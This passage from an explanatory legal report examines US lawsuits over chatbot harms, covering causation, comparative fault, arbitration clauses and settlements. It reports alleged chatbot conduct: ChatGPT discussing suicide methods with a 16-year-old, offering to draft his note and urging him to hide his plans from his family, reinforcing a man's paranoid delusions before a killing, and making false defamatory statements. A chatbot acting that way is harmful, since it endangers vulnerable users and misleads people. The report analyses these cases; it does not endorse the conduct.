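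Goldman's blog concludes that there is no real line between an app's defects and its expression. Dobson Santiago thinks courts can draw one, but concedes that a chatbot's design and output are often the same thing. Hilbert favours holding AI companies responsible, but also sees no clear basis for separating product from speech when "the speech is the harm".

A more workable test might be whether a company could fix the problem without anyone deciding which ideas its chatbot may express. A pharmacy can check its assistant's answers against official drug labels without suppressing an opinion, and a jury can decide whether the pharmacy should have done so without judging a controversial idea. The shopper's claim would then be stronger than the suits over songs and games, where the plaintiffs objected to the ideas themselves. But this test would also have helped the mushroom pickers, and the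 Ninth Circuit rejected their claim. So the shopper would need to persuade a court that a drug assistant is a technical tool like an aeronautical chart, or that composing an answer carries more responsibility than publishing someone else's book.

A pattern is easier to present as a design defect than a single answer is. The Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT advised him to see a doctor less often as his conversations grew longer. If tests showed the same decline for other users, his lawyers could describe it as a property of the system, which engineers could measure and correct. The lawyers would still have to connect the decline to the false reassurance he says he received.

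If courts allow claims about design but bar claims about false statements, liability may give companies reason to make chatbots safer for children but not more truthful. A company could add age checks, reporting buttons and less human-sounding characters without making its chatbot any more accurate.

### Rulings since Garcia

Later decisions have mostly avoided the central questions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The dispute was about whether the case should wait for related state cases, so he did not address whether a chatbot's output is speech or a product. In the Starbuck case, Claims Journal quotes Judge Adams as calling AI "a new frontier for defamation law",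 but she decided the motion on ordinary precedents.

Design claims have gone furthest against social media companies, and one has produced a jury verdict. Those companies mostly display other people's posts, so a court can separate a feature such as endless scrolling from the content more easily than it can with a chatbot.

The next ruling may come in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, brought by Vandana Joshi, who lost her husband in the attack. According to Rinkerman's summary of her complaint, she pleads strict product liability and cites OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product. She alleges that its hazards include false output that appears authoritative. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, and Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No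 decision had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

The twelve ChatGPT cases in San Francisco raise the product question more directly. The motion to group them, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight of the cases. Five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, so age checks alone could not address all of them. As of early December, no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product had been publicly reported. *Winter* does not bind California's state courts, but Tone notes that, under state precedent, those courts weigh the effect on free expression before imposing a duty of care, and require "a very high degree of foreseeability" where the harm is suicide. That is a harder test than the one Garcia passed in Florida.

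## How can a claimant prove that a conversation caused the harm?

Even if a court accepts that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells people, the claimant must still show that the harm would probably not have happened without the conversation and that it was a foreseeable result. Both are hard to prove when the last step was the user's own decision, as in a suicide. The families suing OpenAI over users' deaths have unusually detailed evidence in the chat logs, but as of early December 2026, there was no public report of a judge or jury deciding what caused any of the deaths.

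### Two tests of causation

Under the first test, factual causation, a court compares what happened with what would probably have happened if the company had behaved properly. If the shopper who had a stroke would have bought the tablets without asking the pharmacy's assistant, the assistant's false answer didn't cause the stroke, even if the tablets did. If she would have had the stroke that week anyway, neither the answer nor the tablets caused it.

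In a product liability claim, the claimant must also prove that the defect produced the harmful answer. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers don't know precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others. Engineers can still run the same conversation many times with and without a feature, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier chats, and compare the answers, but nobody can repeat the shopper's week without the conversation to see what the shopper would have done.

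California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are pending, uses a version of this test called "substantial factor". Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* traces it to the state Supreme Court's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). The company's conduct doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, so depression, a lost job and a chatbot can all be causes of the same death. But conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

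The second test limits liability to foreseeable results. If lightning had struck the shopper on her way to buy the tablets, no court would hold the pharmacy liable, even though she would not have been there without the false answer. The claimant must show that the company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, but not the exact sequence of events. A pharmacy can easily foresee that bad advice about blood pressure might lead to a stroke. It is less obvious what a developer should foresee when millions of people talk to its chatbot about all kinds of subjects.

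### When the last act is the user's own

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. They reason that a person who understands what he is doing and chooses to do it is responsible for the result. This rule developed long before psychiatrists understood suicide as they do now, and courts have made several exceptions to it.

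One exception applies when the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to the death. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court decision, a defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A defendant who was careless is liable only if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. The test for carelessness is hard to meet. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a 14-year-old died by suicide after a vice-principal threatened him with punishment. The Ninth Circuit rejected the family's negligence claim because the boy had had time to consider what he was doing.

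Another exception covers people who have a duty to prevent suicide because of their job, such as the staff of a psychiatric hospital. California's Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to church counsellors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where a young man had died after confiding in his pastors. OpenAI could argue that it had even less of a duty than the pastors did. The families can answer that the pastors merely failed to prevent a death, whereas ChatGPT allegedly encouraged and assisted one.

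A third route for the families is a California law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, four of the first eight cases in the San Francisco proceeding use this law to support their negligence claims. It is hard to show that anyone acted deliberately because, as with fraud, nobody at OpenAI knew about the particular conversation, and the model can't commit a crime.

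Criminal courts have accepted that words can cause a suicide. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had told her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide after he hesitated. Prosecutors had to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the families face. They had no recording of the call and relied on a message in which she later described it, whereas a family with a chat log can show a jury every word of the conversation.

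### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and other claims.

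According to the complaint, Adam confided his anxiety to ChatGPT in late 2024, and by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day with it. ChatGPT sometimes suggested he seek help, but it also discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a note. After he had a difficult conversation with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

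The complaint also says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. The flags help the Raines show that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI can hardly argue that the danger could not have been detected when its software flagged it. They are weaker proof that anyone at OpenAI knew, since the complaint does not describe an employee reading the messages. The software also missed the most urgent warning, giving the last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died, a self-harm risk score of 0%.

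To satisfy the first test, the Raines need to describe a safer ChatGPT and show that Adam would probably have lived if he had used it. They point to OpenAI's earlier rules, which from July 2022 instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, the company told the chatbot to give users who raised self-harm space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or end the conversation, without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and called for extra care instead. The Raines allege that Adam's use then rose to more than 300 chats a day in April, from a few dozen in January, and that his messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

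The timing is suggestive, but a boy whose condition was getting worse for other reasons might have turned to a chatbot more often anyway. OpenAI could also argue that he would have found the same information elsewhere. The alleged advice to hide his plans from his family is harder to dismiss, because a search engine would not have given it and it may have removed a real chance that somebody would intervene.

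OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025, arguing that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly asked people in his life for help and been ignored. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

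Adam's history makes factual causation harder to prove. In one of his last conversations, he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But a defendant generally has to take a victim as it finds him, so Adam's vulnerability is no defence if he would not have killed himself without ChatGPT. His vulnerability also helps the Raines argue that the harm was foreseeable, because he had told ChatGPT about it. Hastening a death also counts as causing it. The logs include a date in August that Adam had been considering, so even if he was already planning to die, the Raines can argue that he lost nearly four months in which someone might have helped him.

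The referrals could also help either side, because a jury may see more than 100 of them as evidence of reasonable care, or as evidence that the system detected an emergency each time and continued the conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint also cites OpenAI's later test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of single-question tests, but in only 73.5% of tests with longer conversations.

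OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that its terms of use require people to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used it "in the very way it was programmed to act". The misuse argument looks weak because, in California, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it had foreseen that they would talk to it.

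The case has since become part of proceeding no. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Seven families and users had asked the court to group the lawsuits. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and that the Raines, who had sued more than two months before that group, opposed it. The order created the proceeding on 3 February and paused every case until a single judge took over. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There was no public report of a trial date.

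That article describes a suit with nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law, which represents his father, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he would have died anyway. But it can argue more convincingly that it could not have foreseen the danger, at least until late March, when he allegedly asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself.

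### What chat logs can prove

The Raines had thousands of timestamped messages from their son's last months, while most families have to reconstruct the months before a suicide from memories and perhaps a note. A claimant can use such a log to show which ideas came first from the user and which from the chatbot, whether the user followed a suggestion, and how long the user waited before acting on it. According to their complaint, the Raines would not have known about ChatGPT's role if they had not searched their son's devices.

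Counts from the logs can be misleading, however. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. The plaintiffs present the difference as evidence that the chatbot kept raising the subject. But chatbots write much longer messages than their users do, and a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. A fair comparison would separate messages that encouraged suicide from messages that tried to help.

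Both sides can also choose their excerpts. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selected passages that needed more context. It said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them, and later added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. A jury that reads everything may find support for both sides if the chatbot was kind and sensible for months but dangerous at a few decisive moments.

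People harmed by someone else's conversation with a chatbot usually don't have the log. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend, who was allegedly stalking her, would use ChatGPT to plan violence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to give his chat logs to her lawyers, about a week after she sued. Without such an order, she might have had to guess what the chatbot had told him.

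Even a complete log records only Adam's conversations with the version of ChatGPT he used. An expert could replay his messages to a safer version and show how it would have answered, but a jury would still have to infer Adam's response from what he wrote and what the people who knew him say.

### Why an average effect is not enough

Experiments and health statistics can help estimate how many people a chatbot harms, but they may not prove that it harmed a particular claimant. Suppose researchers establish that 10 in every 100,000 people of a certain kind would suffer some serious harm in a year, and that using a particular chatbot raises the number to 15. If a million such people use it, 150 will be harmed. About 100 of them would have been harmed anyway, and the chatbot is responsible for the other 50.

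Now one of the 150 sues. Without any further evidence about her, the probability that the chatbot caused her harm is

(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3, or about 33%.

The "more likely than not" standard requires a probability above 50%, so the claimant loses, as do the other 149, although everyone agrees that the chatbot harmed 50 of the 150. Statistics alone would get her above 50% only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk, to over 20 in 100,000. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. A California appeal court used the same logic in *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), one of the cases Ayanian cites for the substantial factor test. It held that a doctor's mistake isn't the legal cause of a death if the patient would probably have died anyway.

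The rule can also make a company pay too much. If the chatbot raised the risk to 25 in 100,000, each of the 250 people harmed could show a 60% probability that the chatbot caused their harm, and the company might have to pay all of them, including the 100 it had not harmed. A small increase in the estimated risk can therefore raise a company's expected liability from nothing to more than the harm it caused.

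Individual evidence can change the result. Suppose some users have a log showing that they acted on a specific piece of the chatbot's advice within hours. Such a log exists for 40 of the 50 people the chatbot harmed, but for only 10 of the 100 who would have been harmed anyway. The chatbot was therefore responsible in 40 of the 50 cases with a log, so for a claimant who has one, the probability that it caused her harm rises from 33% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why lawyers care so much about the exact sequence of messages. The 10 people whom the chatbot harmed without leaving such a clear trace would probably lose.

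Real estimates would be less certain than the ones in this example. People in distress may talk to chatbots more, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users wouldn't prove that the chatbot raised it. A randomized experiment would avoid this problem, but researchers can't ethically expose people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide.

### When somebody else is the victim

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot had allegedly reinforced his delusion that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. The deaths led to two lawsuits. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the first, which Adams's heirs brought against OpenAI and Microsoft and which is now part of the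 San Francisco proceeding. Soelberg's estate brought the second, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons*. The ruling was procedural, but his main reason concerned causation. According to Daily Journal, Seeborg saw that the two cases could end differently because one concerns violence against another person and the other suicide. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI might have known that its chatbot could encourage self-harm without knowing that it could encourage a killing.

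The mother's heirs have one clear advantage, because she never used the chatbot and made no decision that OpenAI could blame. But her son's crime was intentional, and courts usually treat someone else's crime as a superseding cause unless it was foreseeable. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. *Lyons* alleges that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence. If a court accepted the comparison to a therapist, victims of violent users might try to rely on *Tarasoff*. A court could easily reject the comparison, since a therapist knows her patient and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

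Vandana Joshi's suit over the shooting at Florida State University raises the same issue with a stranger as the victim. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans, which bears on both foreseeability and duty. Joshi also has to prove that the gunman would probably not have attacked, or would have done less harm, without ChatGPT's alleged encouragement. If he had already decided to attack, evidence that the chatbot agreed with him may not be enough.

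OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs in seven suits accuse the company of failing to alert the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. The flag is strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee violence, but it doesn't prove that a warning would have prevented the shooting. To prove that, the claimants need evidence of what the police would have done with a report and whether they could have acted in time.

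### When the claimant shares the fault

Even a claimant who proves causation may receive only part of her loss, or none of it, if a jury decides that she was also careless. The jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the effect depends on the state. If the total loss is $1 million, the main rules work like this:

| Rule | Claimant 30% at fault | Claimant 50% at fault | Claimant 60% at fault |
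|---|---|---|---|
| Award falls by the claimant's share (California) | $700,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Same, but nothing at 50% or more (Georgia) | $700,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Same, but nothing above 50% (Florida, in most negligence cases) | $700,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Nothing if the claimant was at fault at all (Virginia) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Scott Winters, the pastor who allegedly followed ChatGPT's advice instead of going to hospital, is an obvious candidate for a reduced award. Suicide cases are more complicated. Courts usually reduce a family's wrongful death award by the dead person's share of the fault, but they judge a child against a careful child of the same age and experience. Some courts also refuse to blame people for an act that the defendant had a duty to prevent, as New Jersey's Supreme Court did in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a case about a hospital and a suicidal patient. That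 reasoning could help the Raines only if OpenAI had a comparable duty to protect Adam.

Courts also have to divide fault between defendants and other wrongdoers, which matters most when a user has hurt someone else. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for grief and suffering, but any of them can be made to pay all the financial losses. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man shot at a bar sued its owners for poor security, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the gunman, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. A similar split in the Adams case would leave OpenAI paying a small part of the total, since the financial loss from the death of an 83-year-old is usually low. Florida's Supreme Court took a view more favorable to victims in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), holding that a careless business could not reduce its liability by assigning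 part of the fault to the gunman. Florida's legislature changed this in 2023 for suits against property owners, but Joshi is not suing OpenAI as a property owner.

Jurors may also want to blame the chatbot itself, which can't pay anyone. In an experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

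At first, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case, for a total of 97 such verdicts. When the system was no longer an option, at least some of its share went to the victim, the user or both in 71 of those verdicts (73%), rather than all of it going to the company. Part of this is arithmetic, because the remaining parties' percentages have to add up to 100 when one party drops out. But in 26 of the 95 verdicts where this could be compared (27%), the victim or user received more than a proportional share.

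One participant initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, the company would owe $30,000 under the second allocation. It would have owed $55,000 if the system's entire 15% had been added to the company's original 40%.

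In a final round, the researchers explained the legal rules and showed participants how their percentages would translate into money. Some of these rules had thresholds like those in the table. Participants rarely moved their verdicts across a threshold, so jurors who dislike a harsh rule may not adjust their findings to avoid it.

The participants answered an online survey alone, without hearing from lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. None of the four cases involved a suicide, and in two of them the researchers wrote the facts so that the company did not contribute to the harm, which gave participants a good reason to blame somebody else. The cases also treated the user and the victim as different people. In *Raine* they are the same person, so any blame shifted from ChatGPT to the user or the victim would reduce what the victim's parents receive.

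## Why do so many claims end without a judgment?

A claimant with good evidence of causation may still never get a ruling. Most people misled by a chatbot probably never find out, and many who find out have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The company's terms may keep others out of court, and companies have reason to settle the strongest cases that remain. The shortage of judgments is therefore weak evidence that the claims are bad.

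### Harms that stay hidden or cost too little

Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it. If a man puts off seeing a doctor because a chatbot told him he could wait, and learns months later that he has cancer, he may blame bad luck rather than the advice.

Some claimants discovered the problem by accident. A.F. (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* that she learned what Character.AI's chatbots had been telling her teenage son only when she took his phone to find an explanation for his panic attacks and self-harm. According to Fortune, Robby Starbuck found out what Meta's chatbot was saying about him because a motorcycle dealership he had annoyed posted a screenshot.

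Other claims are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, imagine a passenger whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. Legal advice would cost him $500, while the airline pays its lawyer only an extra $10 per case, so he will probably drop the claim or accept less than it is worth. If a chatbot's mistake cost 100,000 passengers $50 each, perhaps none would sue, even though they would have lost $5 million in total.

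US law has a remedy for this, the class action, in which one case covers everybody with a similar claim. But it suits chatbots badly because judges require the claims to have enough in common, and two users rarely get the same answer or rely on it in the same way. The other option is small claims court. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada that way, but only about 15 months after buying the tickets. A company can pay the occasional claim like his without changing its chatbot.

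### What users agree to

People who use a chatbot usually accept a contract that limits where they can sue and for how much. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover Grok under its developer's new name, differ more than one might expect:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | SpaceXSI (Grok) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
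| Where disputes go | "final and binding arbitration", unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims court allowed | Courts in two Texas counties; arbitration if a court won't enforce that choice | "exclusively in the state or federal courts located in San Francisco" |
| Class actions | Banned | Banned where the law permits | No ban |
| Most the company will pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater, except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
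| Special deadline for suing | None | One year for federal claims, two years and a day for state claims | None |

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker, often a retired judge, who replaces the judge and jury. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but the losing side can rarely appeal, and the decision sets no precedent for later claimants. SpaceXSI's terms generally forbid both sides from revealing even that an arbitration took place, and they bar the arbitrator from granting an injunction.

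Lawyers have responded to bans on class actions by filing hundreds of individual arbitrations at once, which can leave a company owing hundreds of sets of fees. OpenAI's terms make this tactic less effective. When the same lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees, so 500 claims would become ten proceedings.

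Under the caps, a user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even for a stroke. But all three companies' caps apply only as far as the law allows. California, for example, voids contract terms that excuse a company from its own fraud or deliberate harm. Courts are also often reluctant to enforce such caps against people with serious physical injuries. The caps probably matter most for financial losses, where claimants already have the least reason to sue.

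These terms bind only people who agreed to them, so they don't stop a defamation claim by someone who has never used the chatbot. Courts disagree about whether a dead user's arbitration agreement covers the family's own claim for wrongful death. The ChatGPT suits in San Francisco are in open court despite OpenAI's arbitration clause.

### Seven months on where to argue

A.F.'s case shows how much time an arbitration clause can take up. She and another mother sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in December 2024. In March 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to send both families to arbitration, because the children had accepted its terms when they created their accounts. A.F.'s son was 15 at the time.

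The law generally lets minors back out of contracts, and the mothers had tried to do so on their children's behalf. The company replied that its terms left even that question to the arbitrator. According to A.F., it also relied on a $100 cap, warned of years of appeals, and then refused to take part when she filed for arbitration. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that in October 2025 a judge let one child's claims return to court after an arbitrator found that the clause did not cover them. By then, seven months had passed since the company's request, and nobody had decided whether the chatbot was defective.

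Other courts have split over children's contracts. Haynes Boone (2025) reports that a federal court in Texas refused to send an injury claim involving a camera drone to arbitration, because the boy who had accepted the app's terms had validly rejected them. A federal court in California was stricter in a case about the mobile game Coin Master. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025), the court held that a minor who rejects the whole contract must argue the point before the arbitrator. To have a judge decide instead, the minor must specifically reject the provision that gives the arbitrator this power, which a parent without a specialist lawyer is unlikely to know.

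### Terms too faint to bind

A company can enforce its terms only if the user agreed to them. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, Grok user Austin Skaggs brought a proposed class action alleging that xAI, as the company was then called, disclosed users' private queries to others. The company tried to move the case to Texas under its terms, but on 13 August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal court in San Jose held that Skaggs had not agreed to them.

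According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the sign-up page was black, with the notice about the terms in small grey type at the very bottom. Above it was a line for people who already had an account, and Freeman reasoned that a new user would probably stop reading there. Freeman rejected the company's description of this notice, saying that "calling something 'a prominent banner' does not make it so". On the chat screen, a large empty space separated the notice from the box where users type.

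Her ruling concerned only the choice of court, but a user who never agreed to the terms should also escape the cap and the class-action ban. The ruling may not help many people, though. It doesn't bind other judges, and a New York court had enforced similar terms in June against Ashley St. Clair, who conceded that she had seen them. St. Clair had sued over sexual images that she said Grok had made of her, and the company sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by going to court in New York. She called that "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, also calls the changes needed to fix the screens "trivially easy to implement", and a compulsory tick-box would probably have prevented the dispute.

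### What it costs to prove a case

Lawyers for injured people in the United States usually take a share of any money recovered, often about a third, and get nothing if the case fails. So the lawyer decides which claims go ahead. Suppose a user has lost $1 million and has a 30% chance of winning. The claim is worth $300,000 on average, but the lawyer's expected fee is $100,000. If the case would take $250,000 of the firm's time, the firm should turn it down.

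Chatbot lawsuits can easily become expensive. A claimant may need an engineer to explain how a safer design would have behaved and a psychiatrist to explain how the conversation affected the user. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no expert to answer the company's. A company's lawyers can also contest each request for its test results and emails. Amir and colleagues, who write about AI legal services, argue that these costs often make claims too expensive to pursue, which leaves companies with too little reason to be careful.

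Grouping cases helps claimants afford expert evidence. Most could not pay $300,000 for it on their own, but 30 families sharing it would pay $10,000 each. This favours harms that follow a pattern, such as suicides after long conversations with the same model, because a user with an unusual injury has nobody to share the bill with.

Delay adds to the cost of a lawsuit. Walters's case took almost two years to reach summary judgment. The Raines' suit is more than 15 months old and still has no publicly reported trial date. A family with medical bills may accept a low offer rather than wait. The company may have replaced the model several times before a jury hears the case.

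### Why strong cases settle

Suppose a claimant has a 70% chance of winning $2 million. A trial would cost her $500,000 and the company $1 million. On average she would come away with $900,000, while the company would pay $2.4 million in damages and legal costs. Any settlement between those figures leaves both sides better off.

A company facing many similar suits has another reason to settle. If a public defeat would add $50,000 to the cost of settling each of 32 other cases, losing would cost it another $1.6 million. That raises the most it should be willing to pay to settle the first case from $2.4 million to about $3.5 million. The claimant gains nothing from helping the other 32 claimants, so she has no financial reason to hold out for a judgment.

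With a 5% chance of winning, her claim would be worth $100,000 on average, much less than her own costs. The company can expect her to give up. If she doesn't, it may prefer to fight, because paying her would encourage other weak claims and winning would give it a ruling to cite.

When companies settle the strongest claims, the public record can be badly distorted. In a hypothetical group of 200 claims, 100 are strong, each with an 80% chance of winning at trial, and 100 are weak, each with a 10% chance. If all of them went to trial, claimants would win 90, or 45%. If companies settled 90 of the strong claims and fought the rest, claimants would win about 18 of the remaining 110, or 16%. Counting only judgments would therefore make the claims as a whole look much weaker than they were.

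The AI cases fit this pattern loosely. Walters lost at judgment, having shown no financial loss and no reader who believed the accusation, while Megan Garcia got a settlement after her main claims survived a motion to dismiss. But companies don't always settle strong cases. OpenAI is still defending the Raines' suit, which looks stronger than most. Meta and YouTube went to trial in the first social media addiction case and lost. Snap had settled before the trial, and TikTok settled only hours before jury selection (Bloomberg Government, *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial*, 2026).

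### The Character.AI and Meta settlements

Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. KION, a Californian television station, reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that Matthew Bergman represented the claimants in all five. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit.

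The settlement filings did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public report of how much any family received, so outsiders can't tell whether the defendants paid enough to hurt them financially or only enough to avoid the cost of a trial. Settling also spared Garcia's side the risk that an appeals court would rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

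Starbuck's suit against Meta ended even sooner. He sued in Delaware in April 2025, alleging that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6 riot, and the parties settled in August. His complaint, which Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles* reproduces in part, alleges that the falsehoods continued for nine months after he asked Meta to stop. If true, that is the kind of evidence a public figure needs to prove actual malice.

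Under the agreement's unusual public terms, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on bias in its AI, according to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. He and Meta said in a joint statement that the company had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy since it began talking to him. *Meta makes conservative activist an AI bias advisor following lawsuit* reported that Starbuck declined to say whether Meta had paid him.

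Meta may have settled with Starbuck partly because of the strength of his case, but it may have wanted good relations with conservatives more than it feared a Delaware jury. Earlier that year, it had paid $25 million to settle Donald Trump's suit over his suspended accounts, although Section 230 gives platforms broad protection when they moderate content, as Fortune (2025) noted. Google has chosen to fight Starbuck's second suit, which it had less obvious reason to fear than Meta had to fear the first.

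### What a settlement can still do

A settlement may serve a claimant better than a judgment because she gets the money sooner and runs no risk of losing on appeal. Settlements also count toward the company's expected liability, so a settlement gives it the same financial reason to change its chatbot as a verdict of the same size. Burtell and Woodside's prediction can therefore hold without judgments, as long as companies reliably pay.

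Keeping settlements secret weakens their effect on other companies, which may assume that the amounts were low. But Bergman and Google both know what all five Character.AI cases settled for. Even if Bergman can't disclose the figures, he can use them to decide which new cases to take and which offers to reject.

But a settlement sets no precedent, so the next family still has to pay lawyers to argue about whether a chatbot is a product.

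## What do the verdicts against social media companies and the states' suits against OpenAI change?

Two juries found against social media companies in March 2026, and by late November at least eleven states had sued OpenAI. These cases use two ways around the obstacles that stop most private claims over chatbots. A user can sue a company over how it designed its product instead of over the content the product displayed. A state can sue over what the company told the public, usually without proving that any particular person relied on it or lost money. The state's route looks more promising against a chatbot developer, because a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words. But a company accused of misdescribing its product can respond by changing the description without making the product more truthful.

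### A verdict about design

*K.G.M. v. Meta* was the first US lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, began watching YouTube at six and joined Instagram while under its minimum age. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. The judge told the jurors to ignore the posts and videos themselves because of Section 230.

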